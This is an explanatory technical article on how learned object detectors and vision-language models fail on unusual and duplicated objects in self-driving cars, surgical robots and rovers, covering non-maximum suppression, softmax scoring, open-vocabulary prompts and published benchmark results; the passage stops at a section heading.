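# Testing and assuring learned object recognition against unusual and duplicated objects in safety-critical machines

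## How object recognition works, and what makes an object unusual or duplicated

Object recognition is the task of finding and naming the objects in an image or other sensor data. A self-driving car relies on it to brake for a pedestrian, a surgical robot to follow the instruments inside a patient, and a Mars rover to steer around a rock while its operators wait minutes for a radio signal. Most current systems use a *detector*, a learned model that takes in this data and returns boxes, each with a class name and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A detector learns from examples rather than hand-written rules. People draw and label boxes on thousands of images, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its boxes agree with the human ones.

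Learned object recognition works well for objects that resemble the labelled examples in its training data. It works less well for an *unusual object*, meaning a kind absent from that data or a known kind in a rare form, pose or place. It also has trouble with a *duplicated object*, meaning one that appears two or more times in near-identical form in one scene, counting pictures and reflections.

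### From an image to a list of boxes

Suppose a car's front camera captures a 640-by-640-pixel frame showing a bus, a cyclist and two parked cars. Layers of a neural network first turn the pixels into *features*, grids of numbers in which each cell describes the edges, textures and shapes in one patch of the frame. Many detectors compute several such grids. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes one such design, which uses coarse grids to find large objects, such as the bus, and fine grids to find small ones, such as a distant cyclist.

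For each cell, the detector computes a candidate, which consists of four numbers for a box and one score per class. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe their company's detector family in *Ultralytics YOLO26*. In its dense mode, it produces 8,400 candidates per image, one for each cell of three grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20. Nearly all candidates fall on road, sky or walls and get low scores, and a confidence threshold discards them. Surplus boxes remain because several neighbouring cells each produce a decent box around the same object, such as a bus. *Non-maximum suppression* (NMS) then deletes a box when it overlaps a higher-scoring box of the same class too much. This should leave one box per object, but it can also delete a correct box when two cyclists ride side by side.

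Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN propose promising regions, then classify and refine each one. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD predict boxes and classes in a single pass, which is faster. Both end with non-maximum suppression (NMS). DETR, a transformer-based design, learns to output one box for each real object, so it doesn't need NMS. *Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models* (2026) notes that most convolutional detectors still depend on NMS.

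YOLO26 offers both routes. Its default output skips NMS and holds at most 300 boxes. Its dense output uses NMS and is typically slightly more accurate, according to its makers. Jocher and colleagues report that some deployment software lacks an operation that the NMS-free route needs, in which case the exported model automatically falls back to the dense route. A test for surplus boxes on the development computer may therefore not apply to the finished machine, so a builder should check which route runs there.

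A *tracker* links boxes across frames. It predicts where each known object should be next, pairs that prediction with the best-fitting new box and carries the object's identity number forward. A robot that moves slowly through a fixed scene may instead record each object on a map. Both methods can compensate for some errors, such as a box that vanishes for one frame. They can also make an error last, as when two boxes on one bus become two tracks, or when two identical forceps cross and the tracker swaps their identities.

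### Counting right and wrong answers

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a box counts as correct. The usual rule uses *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a person drew a 100-by-100-pixel box around a pedestrian, and the detector returned a box of the same size shifted 20 pixels sideways. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

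Studies differ on whether that is good enough. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018), which presents a collection of street images from 31 European cities, accepts a match above 0.5, so the box would be correct. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.7 for a detector trained to find runways for landing aircraft. At that threshold, the same box would be a *false detection*, a box that matches no real object. The pedestrian would also become a *missed detection*, or false negative, meaning a real object for which the detector returns no box or, in scoring, no box that fits well enough.

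*Precision* is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a street has ten pedestrians and a detector returns nine boxes, eight on different pedestrians and one on a poster, precision is 8/9, or 0.89, and recall is 8/10, or 0.80. Braun and colleagues credit only the highest-scoring match for each object and count the rest as false, so if the detector also puts a second box on one of those eight pedestrians, precision drops to 8/10 and recall does not change.

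A reader can't tell from either number whether the false boxes came from posters or from boxing one person twice. *TIDE* (2020) introduced a toolbox that sorts errors by type for this reason. Which types matter most depends on the task. In the paper's examples, a doctor can correct the outline of a tumour by hand as long as the detector found it, but a robot about to grasp something needs its exact position. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (Poudel, Simon and Linte, 2026) uses the toolbox's six types: a missed object, a box on background, a wrong class, a poor position, a wrong class and poor position together, and a duplicate.

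The *confidence score* is the number between 0 and 1 that a detector attaches to a box. This score may differ from the probability that the detection is correct. Of a hundred boxes scored 0.9, perhaps seventy are correct, and the only way to find out is to count them on labelled images. Raising the confidence threshold, the minimum score for keeping a box, removes false detections but causes the detector to miss more objects. There is no natural threshold. Dario and colleagues arrived at 0.695 for their runway detector, while Poudel and colleagues used 0.28 for one of their surgical detectors. Recall depends on both the confidence threshold and the IoU rule, so a recall figure means very little without them.

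### Fixed class lists, text prompts and vision-language models

A conventional detector has a fixed list of classes, with one score per class and often none for "something else". An object that is not on the list gets either no box or a box with the wrong name, sometimes with a high score. Poudel and colleagues used seven classes of instrument, labelled in 13 videos of robot-assisted prostate surgery. A surgical stapler would have no correct class in that list. A listed class can still have few training examples. The clip applier accounts for only 64 of the 6,170 instrument examples in the training images.

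An *open-vocabulary detector* replaces the fixed list with a text prompt. In the open-vocabulary version of YOLO26, a text encoder turns each prompted name into a vector, and the detector computes a vector for every candidate box. The class score is the inner product of the two vectors, after scaling and shifting. A user can add "wheelchair" to the prompt without retraining the model. The prompt is still a list, however, and it omits any hazard that nobody thought to name. Without a prompt, the model uses a built-in vocabulary. Jocher and colleagues also point out that some things, such as a new kind of industrial defect, are hard to describe briefly. For these, a user can supply a reference image instead.

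A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, sometimes with boxes. The VLMs that Poudel and colleagues tested gave no confidence score for each box, so a designer lacks the number that thresholds and many alarms depend on. The test set had 1,125 frames with 2,861 instruments, and for models without surgical training the prompt listed the seven instrument names. Qwen2.5 left 1,170 instruments without any matching box, and Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, left 1,365. LLaVA1.5 reported all seven instruments in every image, regardless of which were present. After training on 2,324 surgical frames, Qwen2.5 left 329 instruments unmatched and produced no duplicate boxes, while Grounding DINO left 351 unmatched and produced 79 duplicates. The VLMs had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these counts are weak evidence about the largest current models. Qwen2.5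 was better at naming instruments and Grounding DINO was better at locating them, and this difference between VLM and detector seems likely to last.

### Kinds of unusual object and kinds of duplication

It helps to sort unusual objects by what is unfamiliar about them. An object of an *unknown class* belongs to no class the detector has learned. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bear in a residential street. With a *known class in a rare form or pose*, the detector has learned the class but the object's appearance is new. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the self-driving-car safety researcher Koopman recalls that his team found an early system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it on rain or roadworks. With a *known class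 in a strange place*, the object looks ordinary but does not fit its surroundings, as when a storm leaves a tree lying across the road.

The effect of surroundings is hard to measure. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, asked four VLMs 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, choosing objects for which the scene suggested the right answer, such as a bat on a baseball field. They then asked about objects for which the same scenes suggested the wrong answer, such as a vehicle on the baseball field. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from between 96 and 100 to between 58 and 61, where random guessing would give about 50. But the new questions differed in more than how well the object fitted the scene. One asked about a sheep in a picture of a cow, which is also hard because the two animals look alike. In their larger benchmark of 2,000 questions,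 the best model scored about 80 and two open-vocabulary detectors about 72, but the objects that were present came from the smaller half of those in each picture, so size may also have lowered the scores. Strange surroundings very probably hurt recognition, but it is less clear how much of the drop they explain.

Which of the three kinds an object belongs to also depends on the detector. Breitenstein and colleagues classify a person with a wheeled walking frame as a novel object. That person is a rare form of a known class for a detector whose only class for people is "pedestrian", and is not unusual for a detector trained on many walking frames.

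Duplication covers three situations, which cause different harms. In the first, *several real copies* of an object stand in the scene, and the detector may merge or miss some of them. Breitenstein and colleagues include a street demonstration among their examples of known objects in unusual numbers. The second is a *double report*, in which the detector reports one object twice and the machine counts an obstacle or instrument that does not exist. In the third, the detector mistakes *a picture or reflection for an object*, which may make a car brake for a poster.

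Braun and colleagues labelled posters of people and reflections in shop windows as a separate class, and found them among the main sources of false detections. They made up a larger share of the errors when the threshold was tightened to allow fewer false boxes per image, because their boxes had high scores and the stricter threshold removed other errors sooner. The detector dates from 2018, so the exact shares are out of date. It is still worth asking whether a test counts such boxes as errors, because Braun and colleagues note that a more lenient rule could leave them out.

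The table gives an example of each kind in three settings. The bear, the tree, the demonstration and the poster come from the studies above, and the other examples are illustrative.

| | Road | Operating room | Planetary surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown class | A bear in a residential street | A swab, for a detector that lists only instruments | A scrap of parachute, for a detector trained on rocks |
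| Known class, rare form or pose | A lorry on its side | A needle driver seen end-on and covered in blood | A boulder worn by wind to a thin stem |
| Known class, strange place | A fallen tree across the lane | A grasper lying loose, away from the surgeon's work | A stone caught inside the rover's wheel |
| Several real copies | A demonstration | Two identical forceps crossing | A field of similar rocks |
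| One object reported twice | A bus with one box on the front and one on the whole | One instrument with a box on the tip and another on the shaft | One rock boxed with and without its shadow |
| Picture or reflection | A life-size poster of a person | Forceps mirrored in a steel retractor | A rock mirrored in a shiny panel of the lander |

### Out-of-distribution is not the same as rare

*Out-of-distribution* (OOD) means unlike the model's training data, and *in-distribution* (ID) means like it. For a detector, OOD usually refers to an object that belongs to none of the classes it was trained on. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, describes the same convention. OOD detection looks for new classes, while known classes with changed lighting, style or quality count as ID because the model should cope with them. Dario and colleagues also count changes in appearance as OOD. If a supplier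 quotes a success rate for OOD detection in the narrow sense, that rate does not cover an overturned lorry or a fallen tree, because both belong to known classes.

An *edge case* is a rare object or situation that the system must still handle safely. Rarity depends on how often something occurs in the world, while OOD depends on the training set, so a common object can be OOD and a rare one can be ID. Yellow raincoats are common on wet days but OOD for a detector trained only on footage shot in sunshine. Wheelchairs are uncommon on most roads but ID for a detector trained on ten thousand pictures of them. Intuition alone can mislead people about which situations are unusual. Breitenstein and colleagues list a major rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly, but Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that the BMW and Daimler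 systems that take over the driving under limited conditions work only in traffic jams.

Their remedy is to define a corner case purely by the training data, so that a case stops being one once suitable examples are added. Koopman similarly uses "edge case" for anything under-represented in training, including common objects. That wording suits an engineer who is looking for gaps in the data, but it would leave no word for a hazard that is rare yet well covered in training. Such a hazard still needs its own test because ordinary driving supplies so few examples. Good coverage also does not guarantee correct recognition, as Dario and colleagues stress that a model can be right on out-of-distribution inputs and wrong on in-distribution ones.

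The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which the makers intend a system to operate. An object can lie inside the ODD and still be OOD, for example if the ODD includes rain but the makers trained the system only on dry roads. Training data can also fall outside the ODD. When Dario and colleagues compared a public set of 12,212 runway training images with the approach positions and angles in their ODD, only 7,868 (about 64%) fell inside it.

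*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) observes that a model without a special mechanism cannot recognise when an input is far from its training data. Designers therefore often add a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks the detector in operation and raises an alarm when the detector's output should not be trusted. The developer then has to persuade a regulator, a hospital or a mission manager that the detector and monitor together are good enough. The developer does this with a *safety case*, a document that presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

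## Tracing how recognition fails on an unusual object

Suppose a mattress has fallen off a lorry into a car's lane, and the car's detector has learned only the classes car, person and cyclist. The detector has no correct class to choose, so it may miss the mattress or mislabel it, possibly with an overconfident score, according to *Detecting What Matters* (2025), a paper on 3D detection for self-driving cars. On video, the label can also change from one frame to the next.

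### No box at all

Misses often start with the labels. During training, a matching step compares each candidate box with the boxes that people drew. A candidate that fits a drawn box gets that object's class as its target. Every other candidate gets the target "background", and training pushes its class scores down, whether it covers empty road or an object that nobody labelled. If mattresses, pushchairs or stacks of pallets appear in the training images without boxes, the detector learns to score them as low as tarmac. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, note that detectors usually learn unknown objects as background in this way. An object that never appeared in the training images was not itself trained as background, but it may still resemble the clutter that the detector learned to suppress.

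In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) measured how similar a detector's confidence scores are for unknown objects and background. They ran Deformable DETR, a detector trained on the 80 classes of the COCO photo collection, on 890 photographs in which annotators had boxed 4,943 objects from those classes and 1,853 objects of other kinds. They compared the scores using the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is roughly the average amount the scores in one group would have to shift to match those in another. The scores for known objects were 0.530 away from those for background, but the scores for unknown objects were only 0.126 away. A threshold strict enough to remove the background will therefore also remove many unknown objects.

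The network still held some information about these objects. When Zhang, Lu and Betz combined the confidence score with a value from the detector's last hidden layer and the size and position of the box, the distance between unknown objects and background rose to 0.538. This took a few minutes of extra training on a few hundred images in which unknown objects were labelled. Even then, recall for unknown objects was only 39.2%, averaged over lenient and strict IoU thresholds.

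When a detector misses an object, its log has no entry for that object, not even one with a low score, unless the engineers kept the candidates that fell below the threshold. They have to look for other evidence, such as a safety driver braking for no recorded reason, or a cluster of points from the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) with no detection box around it.

Li, Chen and colleagues used lidar to find unusual objects in recorded driving. Their software grouped the lidar points into clusters and projected them onto the camera image. It then discarded buildings, vegetation and other background, along with anything that overlapped a detection of a common class. Each remaining cluster was probably a nearby object that the detector had failed to recognise. On a collection of one million scenes, this filtering removed nearly 90%, and people picked 1,057 scenes from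 the rest.

An operator could run the same search on its own logs, but the search would miss some objects. On a separate set of scenes, the software boxed about 45% of the large unusual objects and 24% of the medium-sized ones at an IoU of 0.5. It also first deletes points at ground level, so it will tend to miss low objects.

### A confident wrong name

The last layer of a detector gives each class a raw score, which can be any number. Many detectors convert these scores into percentages with a function called *softmax*. For a class k with raw score z_k, the formula is:

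p_k = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j)

Suppose the box around the mattress gets raw scores of 4 for car, 1 for person and 0 for cyclist. Then e^4 is 54.6, e^1 is 2.7 and e^0 is 1, which add up to 58.3. The result for car is 54.6/58.3, or about 94%. Any object with these raw scores gets the same result, whether it is a car, a mattress or a cow. Because the percentages must add up to 100, the 94% only compares car with person and cyclist, and no set of raw scores can make softmax produce a result that means "none of these". Using softmax this way involves the *closed-set assumption* that every object the system meets belongs to a class on its list.

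Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Raw scores of 0, −3 and −4 might indicate that the detector found little evidence for any class, but the gaps between them are the same as before, so softmax still gives the car class 94%.

Many detectors add a "background" class to the sum, but they learn it mainly from road, sky and walls. If the mattress gets a background score of 0, the car's share only drops to 92%. If the background score is high enough to win, the detector discards the box and misses the mattress. Other detectors score each class separately with a *sigmoid* function, so the percentages don't have to add up to 100. With raw scores of 0, −3 and −4, the car would then get 50% and the other two under 5%. These percentages overstate the match less, but if all the scores are low, the detector again outputs no box. Without an output for "unknown object", a detector can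 only mislabel the mattress or miss it.

The level of the raw scores, which softmax discards, is not by itself a reliable warning of an unlisted object. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested five image classifiers that match pictures to text. On all five, the raw similarity between picture and text was worse than the softmax score at separating correct names from names given to unlisted objects.

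In a log, a misclassified object looks like any other detection, with a class, a high score and a well-placed box. An engineer can find the error only by checking the class against other evidence, such as a lidar measurement showing that a "car" is 30 centimetres tall. The error matters because the planning software may use the class to predict how an object will move and how bad a collision would be. Mistaking a van for a lorry may do little harm, but mistaking a deer for a traffic sign could lead the planner to predict that it will stay still.

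Even detectors designed to recognise unknown objects misname some of them. On the 890 photographs described above, Zhang, Lu and Betz counted how often each of four earlier designs of this type gave an unknown object a known name, and the totals ranged from 881 to 4,131. Their own method reduced the count to 308. The photographs contained only 1,853 unknown objects, so the highest counts must include several wrong boxes on the same object.

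### A name that changes from frame to frame

An unfamiliar object may also get similar scores for several classes. Suppose that in one frame the mattress scores 1.2 for car, 1.0 for person and 0.9 for cyclist. Softmax turns these scores into 39%, 32% and 29%, so the system labels the mattress a car. In the next frame, a shadow lowers the car score by 0.3, and "person" leads with 36%. For a real car with scores of 6, 1 and 0, the same shadow would leave "car" at about 99%.

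The confidence threshold determines what the rest of the machine receives. At a threshold of 0.3, the box stays but its label changes from car to person. Raising the threshold to 0.38 removes the box in the second frame, though it may return in the third.

Some trackers can make this worse because they pair a new box only with an existing track of the same class. If the class assigned to an object changes, the tracker ends one track and starts another, which has no history from which to estimate speed or direction. This fault contributed to the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

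This failure is the easiest to find in a log. An engineer can search for tracks whose class keeps changing, or for a chain of short tracks in which each begins where the previous one ended. Counting these events takes little effort and is useful because most tests of rare objects use still images, which cannot show how often the class changes. A stable class is only weak evidence of correct recognition, however, since a mattress that scores 4, 1 and 0 in every frame will remain a "car" throughout.

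### Fixed class lists on real rare objects

The best-known test of these failures on real roads is the CODA dataset of Li, Chen and colleagues. Its 1,500 scenes from Germany, Singapore and China contain 5,937 objects marked with bounding boxes, in 34 classes. More than 90% of the objects belong to classes that common driving datasets leave out. Some, such as dogs and wheelchairs, are uncommon on the road, but most are ordinary traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment.

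The team tested detectors trained on three large driving datasets. For the main result they ignored the class names, so a box on a dog counted as correct even if the detector called it a pedestrian. The best detector, a RetinaNet model trained on the BDD100K dataset, reached a mean average recall of 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on ordinary scenes from its own dataset. This measure averages recall over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so both loose boxes and missed objects lower the score. At an IoU of 0.5 alone, the best detector found only about 25% of the objects. Detectors trained on BDD100K generally did best, which Li, Chen and colleagues attribute to that dataset's longer list of labelled classes.

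The detectors also did worse on unusual examples of familiar classes (pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles). Their average recall on these examples ranged from 18.5% to 34.6%, while they scored between 40% and 60% on their own datasets. Similarly, when Alcorn and colleagues (2019) turned 3D computer models of familiar objects into odd poses, an image classifier misnamed the objects in most of those poses.

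The CODA figures are out of date, and they were pessimistic even in 2022, because the largest part of the dataset was built by removing objects that a strong detector had already recognised. The 12.8% shows that these detectors could miss most of a set chosen to be difficult, but it does not estimate how often a car would miss an obstacle in ordinary driving.

### Whether broad pretraining removes the problem

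Open-vocabulary detectors and vision-language models learn from much larger collections of images and text, which probably include plenty of mattresses and deer. In tests on real objects, these models miss far fewer obstacles of a reasonable size if the prompt suits the model, but they are still unreliable at naming what they find and at finding small objects.

*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison, using 179 real photographs from LostAndFound, a dataset of toys, boxes and other small hazards placed on roads. Each photograph had one labelled object. A detection counted if its confidence score was at least 0.1 and its IoU was above 0.5. Faster R-CNN, a conventional detector trained on the 80 COCO classes, missed 142 of the 179 objects. The table shows how many objects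 each open-vocabulary detector missed with five general prompts, with the number of boxes that did not match the labelled object in brackets.

| Prompt | Grounding DINO | OmDet | MDETR | YOLO-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "object" | 25 (1,888) | 27 (368) | 38 (812) | 157 (0) |
| "object", "animal", "person" | 12 (2,540) | 15 (1,486) | 19 (635) | 95 (561) |
| "object on the street" | 17 (2,033) | 53 (393) | 18 (835) | 46 (197) |
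| "obstacle on the street" | 61 (1,562) | 25 (794) | 75 (582) | 170 (1) |
| "something on the street" | 79 (2,400) | 140 (214) | 59 (428) | 139 (71) |

With its best prompt, Grounding DINO missed 12 objects, or 7%, while Faster R-CNN missed 79%. But changing the prompt from "object on the street" to "obstacle on the street" raised YOLO-World's misses from 46 to 170 and reduced OmDet's from 53 to 25. No general rule about good wording would have predicted both results, so a builder should treat the prompt as part of the design and repeat the tests whenever it changes.

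The low miss counts also come with many extra boxes. With its best prompt, Grounding DINO returned about 14 unmatched boxes per photograph. Many of these may be real objects rather than errors, since a parked car is also an "object", but the machine still needs another way to tell which of the 15 boxes is the obstacle. Describing the obstacle in the prompt does not seem to work well. *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann, 2024) reports that a detector prompted for "unusual items found on an isolated road" sometimes boxed ordinary cars.

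Ilyas and colleagues found that the models also often did worse on small objects far from the camera. The 179 photographs would not show this, because Mütze and colleagues left out any object smaller than 3,000 pixels, about the area of a 55-by-55-pixel square. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes COOOL, a collection of dashcam videos in which many hazards are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels when a driver begins to react. Pixel counts from different cameras are only roughly comparable, but the test on the 179 photographs seems to have excluded many of the objects that a car most needs to find early.

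#### What the prompt must already name

Given a general prompt such as "object", a model finds things without identifying them. To get useful names, a designer has to supply a list, which reintroduces the closed-set assumption no matter how many kinds of object the model saw in training.

Miller and colleagues tested this by running seven open-vocabulary detectors twice on each of 4,952 COCO photographs. The first run used all 80 class names and showed how many objects the detector could name correctly. The second run used only the names of classes that were not in the photograph, so every box the detector returned was wrong. They then looked for a confidence threshold that would keep the correct boxes and remove the wrong ones. When the threshold kept 95% of the correct boxes, only 5.9% to 21.9% of the remaining boxes were correct, depending on the detector. A threshold strict enough to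 make 95% of the remaining boxes correct discarded more than half of the correct ones.

The seven detectors are several years old, and newer ones may separate the two groups better. But newer models still have the underlying limit if they compare each object with a finite list. Adding every noun in the dictionary to the list is not an easy solution. Miller and colleagues found that image classifiers given longer lists became worse both at naming listed objects and at rejecting unlisted ones.

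Some objects are hard to describe in words. Akl, Avendano Arbelaez and colleagues (2026), in *Show, Don't Tell*, wanted a robot to sort objects that people had just made by hand. Models failed to recognise one of these objects, a colourful toy, from prompts such as "green yellow red worm toy". The team also tested three models on first-person videos of people handling Meccano parts. With prompts written by a person, mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.19 for Grounding DINO, 0.05 for Rex-Omni and 0.03 for YOLO-World. With prompts written by a GPT model, all three scored 0.00.

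On one set of the team's own objects, Rex-Omni had a recall of 0.97 but a mean average precision of only 0.06. It may have found the objects without being able to tell them apart, which would make it little use to a robot that must pick up a particular part. Akl and colleagues instead trained a small detector on a video of a person handling the objects, but this raised mean average precision on that set only to 0.10.

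#### Recognising the danger without the name

A car may not need to identify an object as a mattress if it can estimate how severe a collision with it would be. In *VOLA*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to assign each pixel one of five collision-severity ranks, with unprotected people and animals at the top. The training images all came from a driving simulator, but the test included real photographs of animals and lost cargo. A model built on the internal features of Qwen3.5, a vision-language model, reached a mean recall of 69.4% for the correct rank, compared with 57.1% for the best model without language training.

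This is good evidence that broad pretraining carries over to unfamiliar objects. The benefit depends on how a designer uses the model, because prompting a vision-language model in words reached 53.9% at best, less than the model with no language training. Even at 69.4%, many dangerous objects get the wrong rank.

Larger models that describe a scene in words have a related weakness. Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, tested 25 models on 1,709 dashcam clips of collisions, near misses and other unusual events. GPT-5 correctly answered that something unusual or dangerous was happening in 97.83% of the clips, but every clip contained such an event, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When GPT-5 had to explain its answer, only 46.52% of its explanations matched the real event, the best result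 of any model. When the prompt asked only for a detailed description, with no hint of danger, the figure fell to 31.19%.

Manalu and colleagues tested whole events, so some of these errors concern timing or blame rather than object recognition. Stronger models than GPT-5 have also appeared since. The fall from 46.52% to 31.19% still matters to a designer, because a machine on the road gets no warning that the next few seconds will be unusual. The models also wrote fluent descriptions that left out the hazard or added vehicles that were not there. Fine-tuning on driving data gave no consistent advantage.

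Recognition is also useful only if the machine acts on it. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) found that six models that drive directly from camera images often barely reacted to objects edited into their path, although brief extra training made one brake much more reliably.

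## Tracing how recognition fails when an object appears more than once

A detector that has thoroughly learned to recognize chairs, forceps or pedestrians can label two of them correctly when they are side by side, but still miscount them or confuse one with the other. The table separates five such failures. They leave different traces in a log, and fixing one can make another worse.

| Failure | Usual cause | What an engineer sees |
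|---|---|---|
| Copies merged into one | NMS deletes the second object's box, or one box covers both objects | An object vanishes as it nears a look-alike and returns when they part |
| One object reported twice | A surplus box survives, or a map gains a new entry for an old object | Two boxes that always move together, or two map entries very close to each other |
| Wrong copy selected | Several objects fit the description or the predicted position | A well-placed box with a good score, on the wrong object |
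| Copies miscounted | Merges and double reports, or a VLM that gives the usual number | A wrong total, often with nothing to show where the error lies |
| Picture or reflection taken for an object | The camera receives much the same light from both | A steady, high-scoring box on a flat or shiny surface |

### Non-maximum suppression with numbers

Two pedestrians wait at a kerb, one partly behind the other. Each has a bounding box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the second box sits 30 pixels to the side of the first. The boxes share 70 × 200 = 14,000 pixels and together cover 26,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.54. If the IoU limit for non-maximum suppression (NMS) is 0.5, NMS removes the lower-scoring box, and the car's planner receives one pedestrian instead of two.

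If two boxes of equal size and width w sit at the same vertical position in the image, and one is shifted sideways by d, their IoU is (w − d)/(w + d). At a limit of 0.5, the detector keeps both pedestrians' boxes only if they are at least a third of a width apart. Raising the limit to 0.7 reduces that distance to about 18% of a width, which keeps the second pedestrian's box but also lets through more surplus boxes. The table compares the first pedestrian's box with four lower-scoring boxes that a detector might also return.

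| Other box | IoU | Limit of 0.5 | Limit of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second pedestrian, 30 pixels to the side | 0.54 | Deleted, wrongly | Kept, rightly |
| A second pedestrian, 15 pixels to the side | 0.74 | Deleted, wrongly | Deleted, wrongly |
| The same pedestrian from head to thighs, 100 by 120 | 0.60 | Deleted, rightly | Kept, wrongly |
| The same pedestrian from head to waist, 100 by 90 | 0.45 | Kept, wrongly | Kept, wrongly |

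No limit gets all four right, because it would have to be below 0.45 to remove the head-to-waist box and above 0.74 to keep the closer pedestrian. Some designs lower the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting it, but the same choice of which boxes to keep then depends on the confidence threshold.

NMS usually ignores overlaps between boxes of different classes, so if the detector draws one "person" box and one "cyclist" box around someone pushing a bicycle, both remain. Unusual objects often score similarly for several classes, so they are more likely to be reported twice.

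A merge can also happen before NMS, when the detector draws one wide box around both pedestrians. That box is 130 pixels wide and has an IoU of 0.77 with each of them, so a test would score it as one correct detection and one miss. An engineer can tell the two causes apart by recording the candidate boxes from before NMS. If they include a good box for the second pedestrian that NMS then deleted, the limit is at fault. Otherwise, the detector needs better training. A tester can provoke either failure by copying an object within an image.

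### One-to-one matching in transformer detectors

DETR and its successors are trained to avoid duplicate boxes, which NMS removes by a fixed rule. They use a set of *queries*, each of which can report one object. For every training image, a matching step pairs each labelled object with exactly one query. All the other queries get the target "no object", even if one of them has an excellent box on an object already paired with another query. Training therefore directly penalises a second box on the same object.

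To follow that rule, a query needs information about the other queries' predictions. It gets this through *self-attention*, a step in which every query takes in information from every other query. In a separate step, *cross-attention*, each query takes in features from the image. *DS-Det* (Cao, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes the two steps as having opposite effects, since cross-attention gathers several queries around the same object and self-attention spreads them out again.

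Cao and colleagues measured the effect of self-attention by removing it from DINO, a detector of this family, and testing the result on COCO photographs. Average precision fell from 49.0 to 44.1, but average recall fell only from 72.7 to 72.1. The detector still found nearly all the same objects and lost precision mostly to extra boxes. They also built a version with a variable number of queries and no self-attention. Adding NMS to it raised precision from 46.8 to 47.5 but cut recall from 71.9 to 69.3, presumably because NMS deleted some correct boxes. Adding self-attention instead gave a precision of 49.1 and a recall of 73.1. This is fairly good evidence that learned duplicate removal loses fewer real objects than NMS, although COCO is a general photo collection and the test did not measure performance on identical neighbours separately.

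A detector can still report the same object twice. Matching each object with a single query gives the detector few positive examples, so many designs speed up training by also matching several queries to each object. Cao and colleagues argue that training the same weights with both kinds of matching gives the detector conflicting signals about whether to report an object once or several times.

The number of queries also limits how many objects a detector can find. In most of these detectors, the designer fixes this number in advance, so the detector must miss some objects when a scene contains more objects than queries. Adding queries takes much more computation, because doubling their number quadruples the comparisons in self-attention.

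Near-identical objects side by side are probably the hardest case for an NMS-free detector. Two queries carry almost the same features whether they fall on two matching pairs of forceps or on the same pair, so the network can use only a small difference in position to determine whether to keep both. A builder who picks such a detector to avoid the overlap limit should still test it on touching copies of the objects that matter.

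### Double reports in a robot's map

Each time a mapping robot sees a chair, it has to decide whether that chair is already on its map. *A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping* (Lilja, Hübel and colleagues, 2026) gives this decision to a vision-language model. The map is a text list that records each object's name, a short description and its 3D position. For every new image, the model receives the entries for objects that should be in view and writes instructions to add, edit or remove objects. The system does not use separate tracking or geometric matching to correct these instructions.

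Lilja and colleagues ran a two-billion-parameter version on a four-legged Spot robot in a laboratory, an office and an outdoor campus. In the office, where much of the furniture was repeated or similar-looking, the main problems were vague descriptions and duplicate entries rather than missing objects. A leather armchair was described as a "dark chair", and one server rack was recorded as several computer towers. The researchers saw more duplicates on the robot than in their benchmark scenes, probably, they think, because the robot estimated its own position less accurately. They don't report the number of duplicates, so the frequency of this failure is unknown.

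Position errors can make a robot confuse similar pieces of furniture. For example, two chairs stand along a wall at 2.0 and 2.6 metres, and the robot's position estimate drifts by 40 centimetres between two visits. The robot places the first chair at 2.4 metres, closer to the second chair's entry than to the first chair's own entry. It may then add a third chair that does not exist or update the wrong entry. If the first chair were alone in the room, a rule that merges similar objects within half a metre would absorb the error. With chairs 60 centimetres apart, the same rule leaves a margin of only 10 centimetres before it merges real neighbours. The same ambiguity arises on a larger scale when whole places look alike.

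People who walked around also caused duplicates, because the model tended to add a new entry at each new position. Images taken very close together gave it more chances to add the same object again. The team chose one image per half metre of travel, since wider spacing made the robot miss objects.

Removing false and duplicate entries from a robot's map afterwards only partly works. In a controlled test on single images, vision-language models without special training removed almost none of these entries. The trained versions removed between 57% and 83% of them but also wrongly changed or removed 10% to 25% of the correct entries. In one benchmark scene, the model correctly deleted duplicate chairs but also deleted a real thermos flask and water bottle. A builder should measure wrong removals along with duplicates, especially if the robot uses the map to avoid obstacles.

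A VLM can also repeat itself without any map. When Lilja and colleagues asked the untrained four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-4B to list the objects in an image, it got stuck repeating objects on 40% of images.

### The right kind of object, the wrong copy

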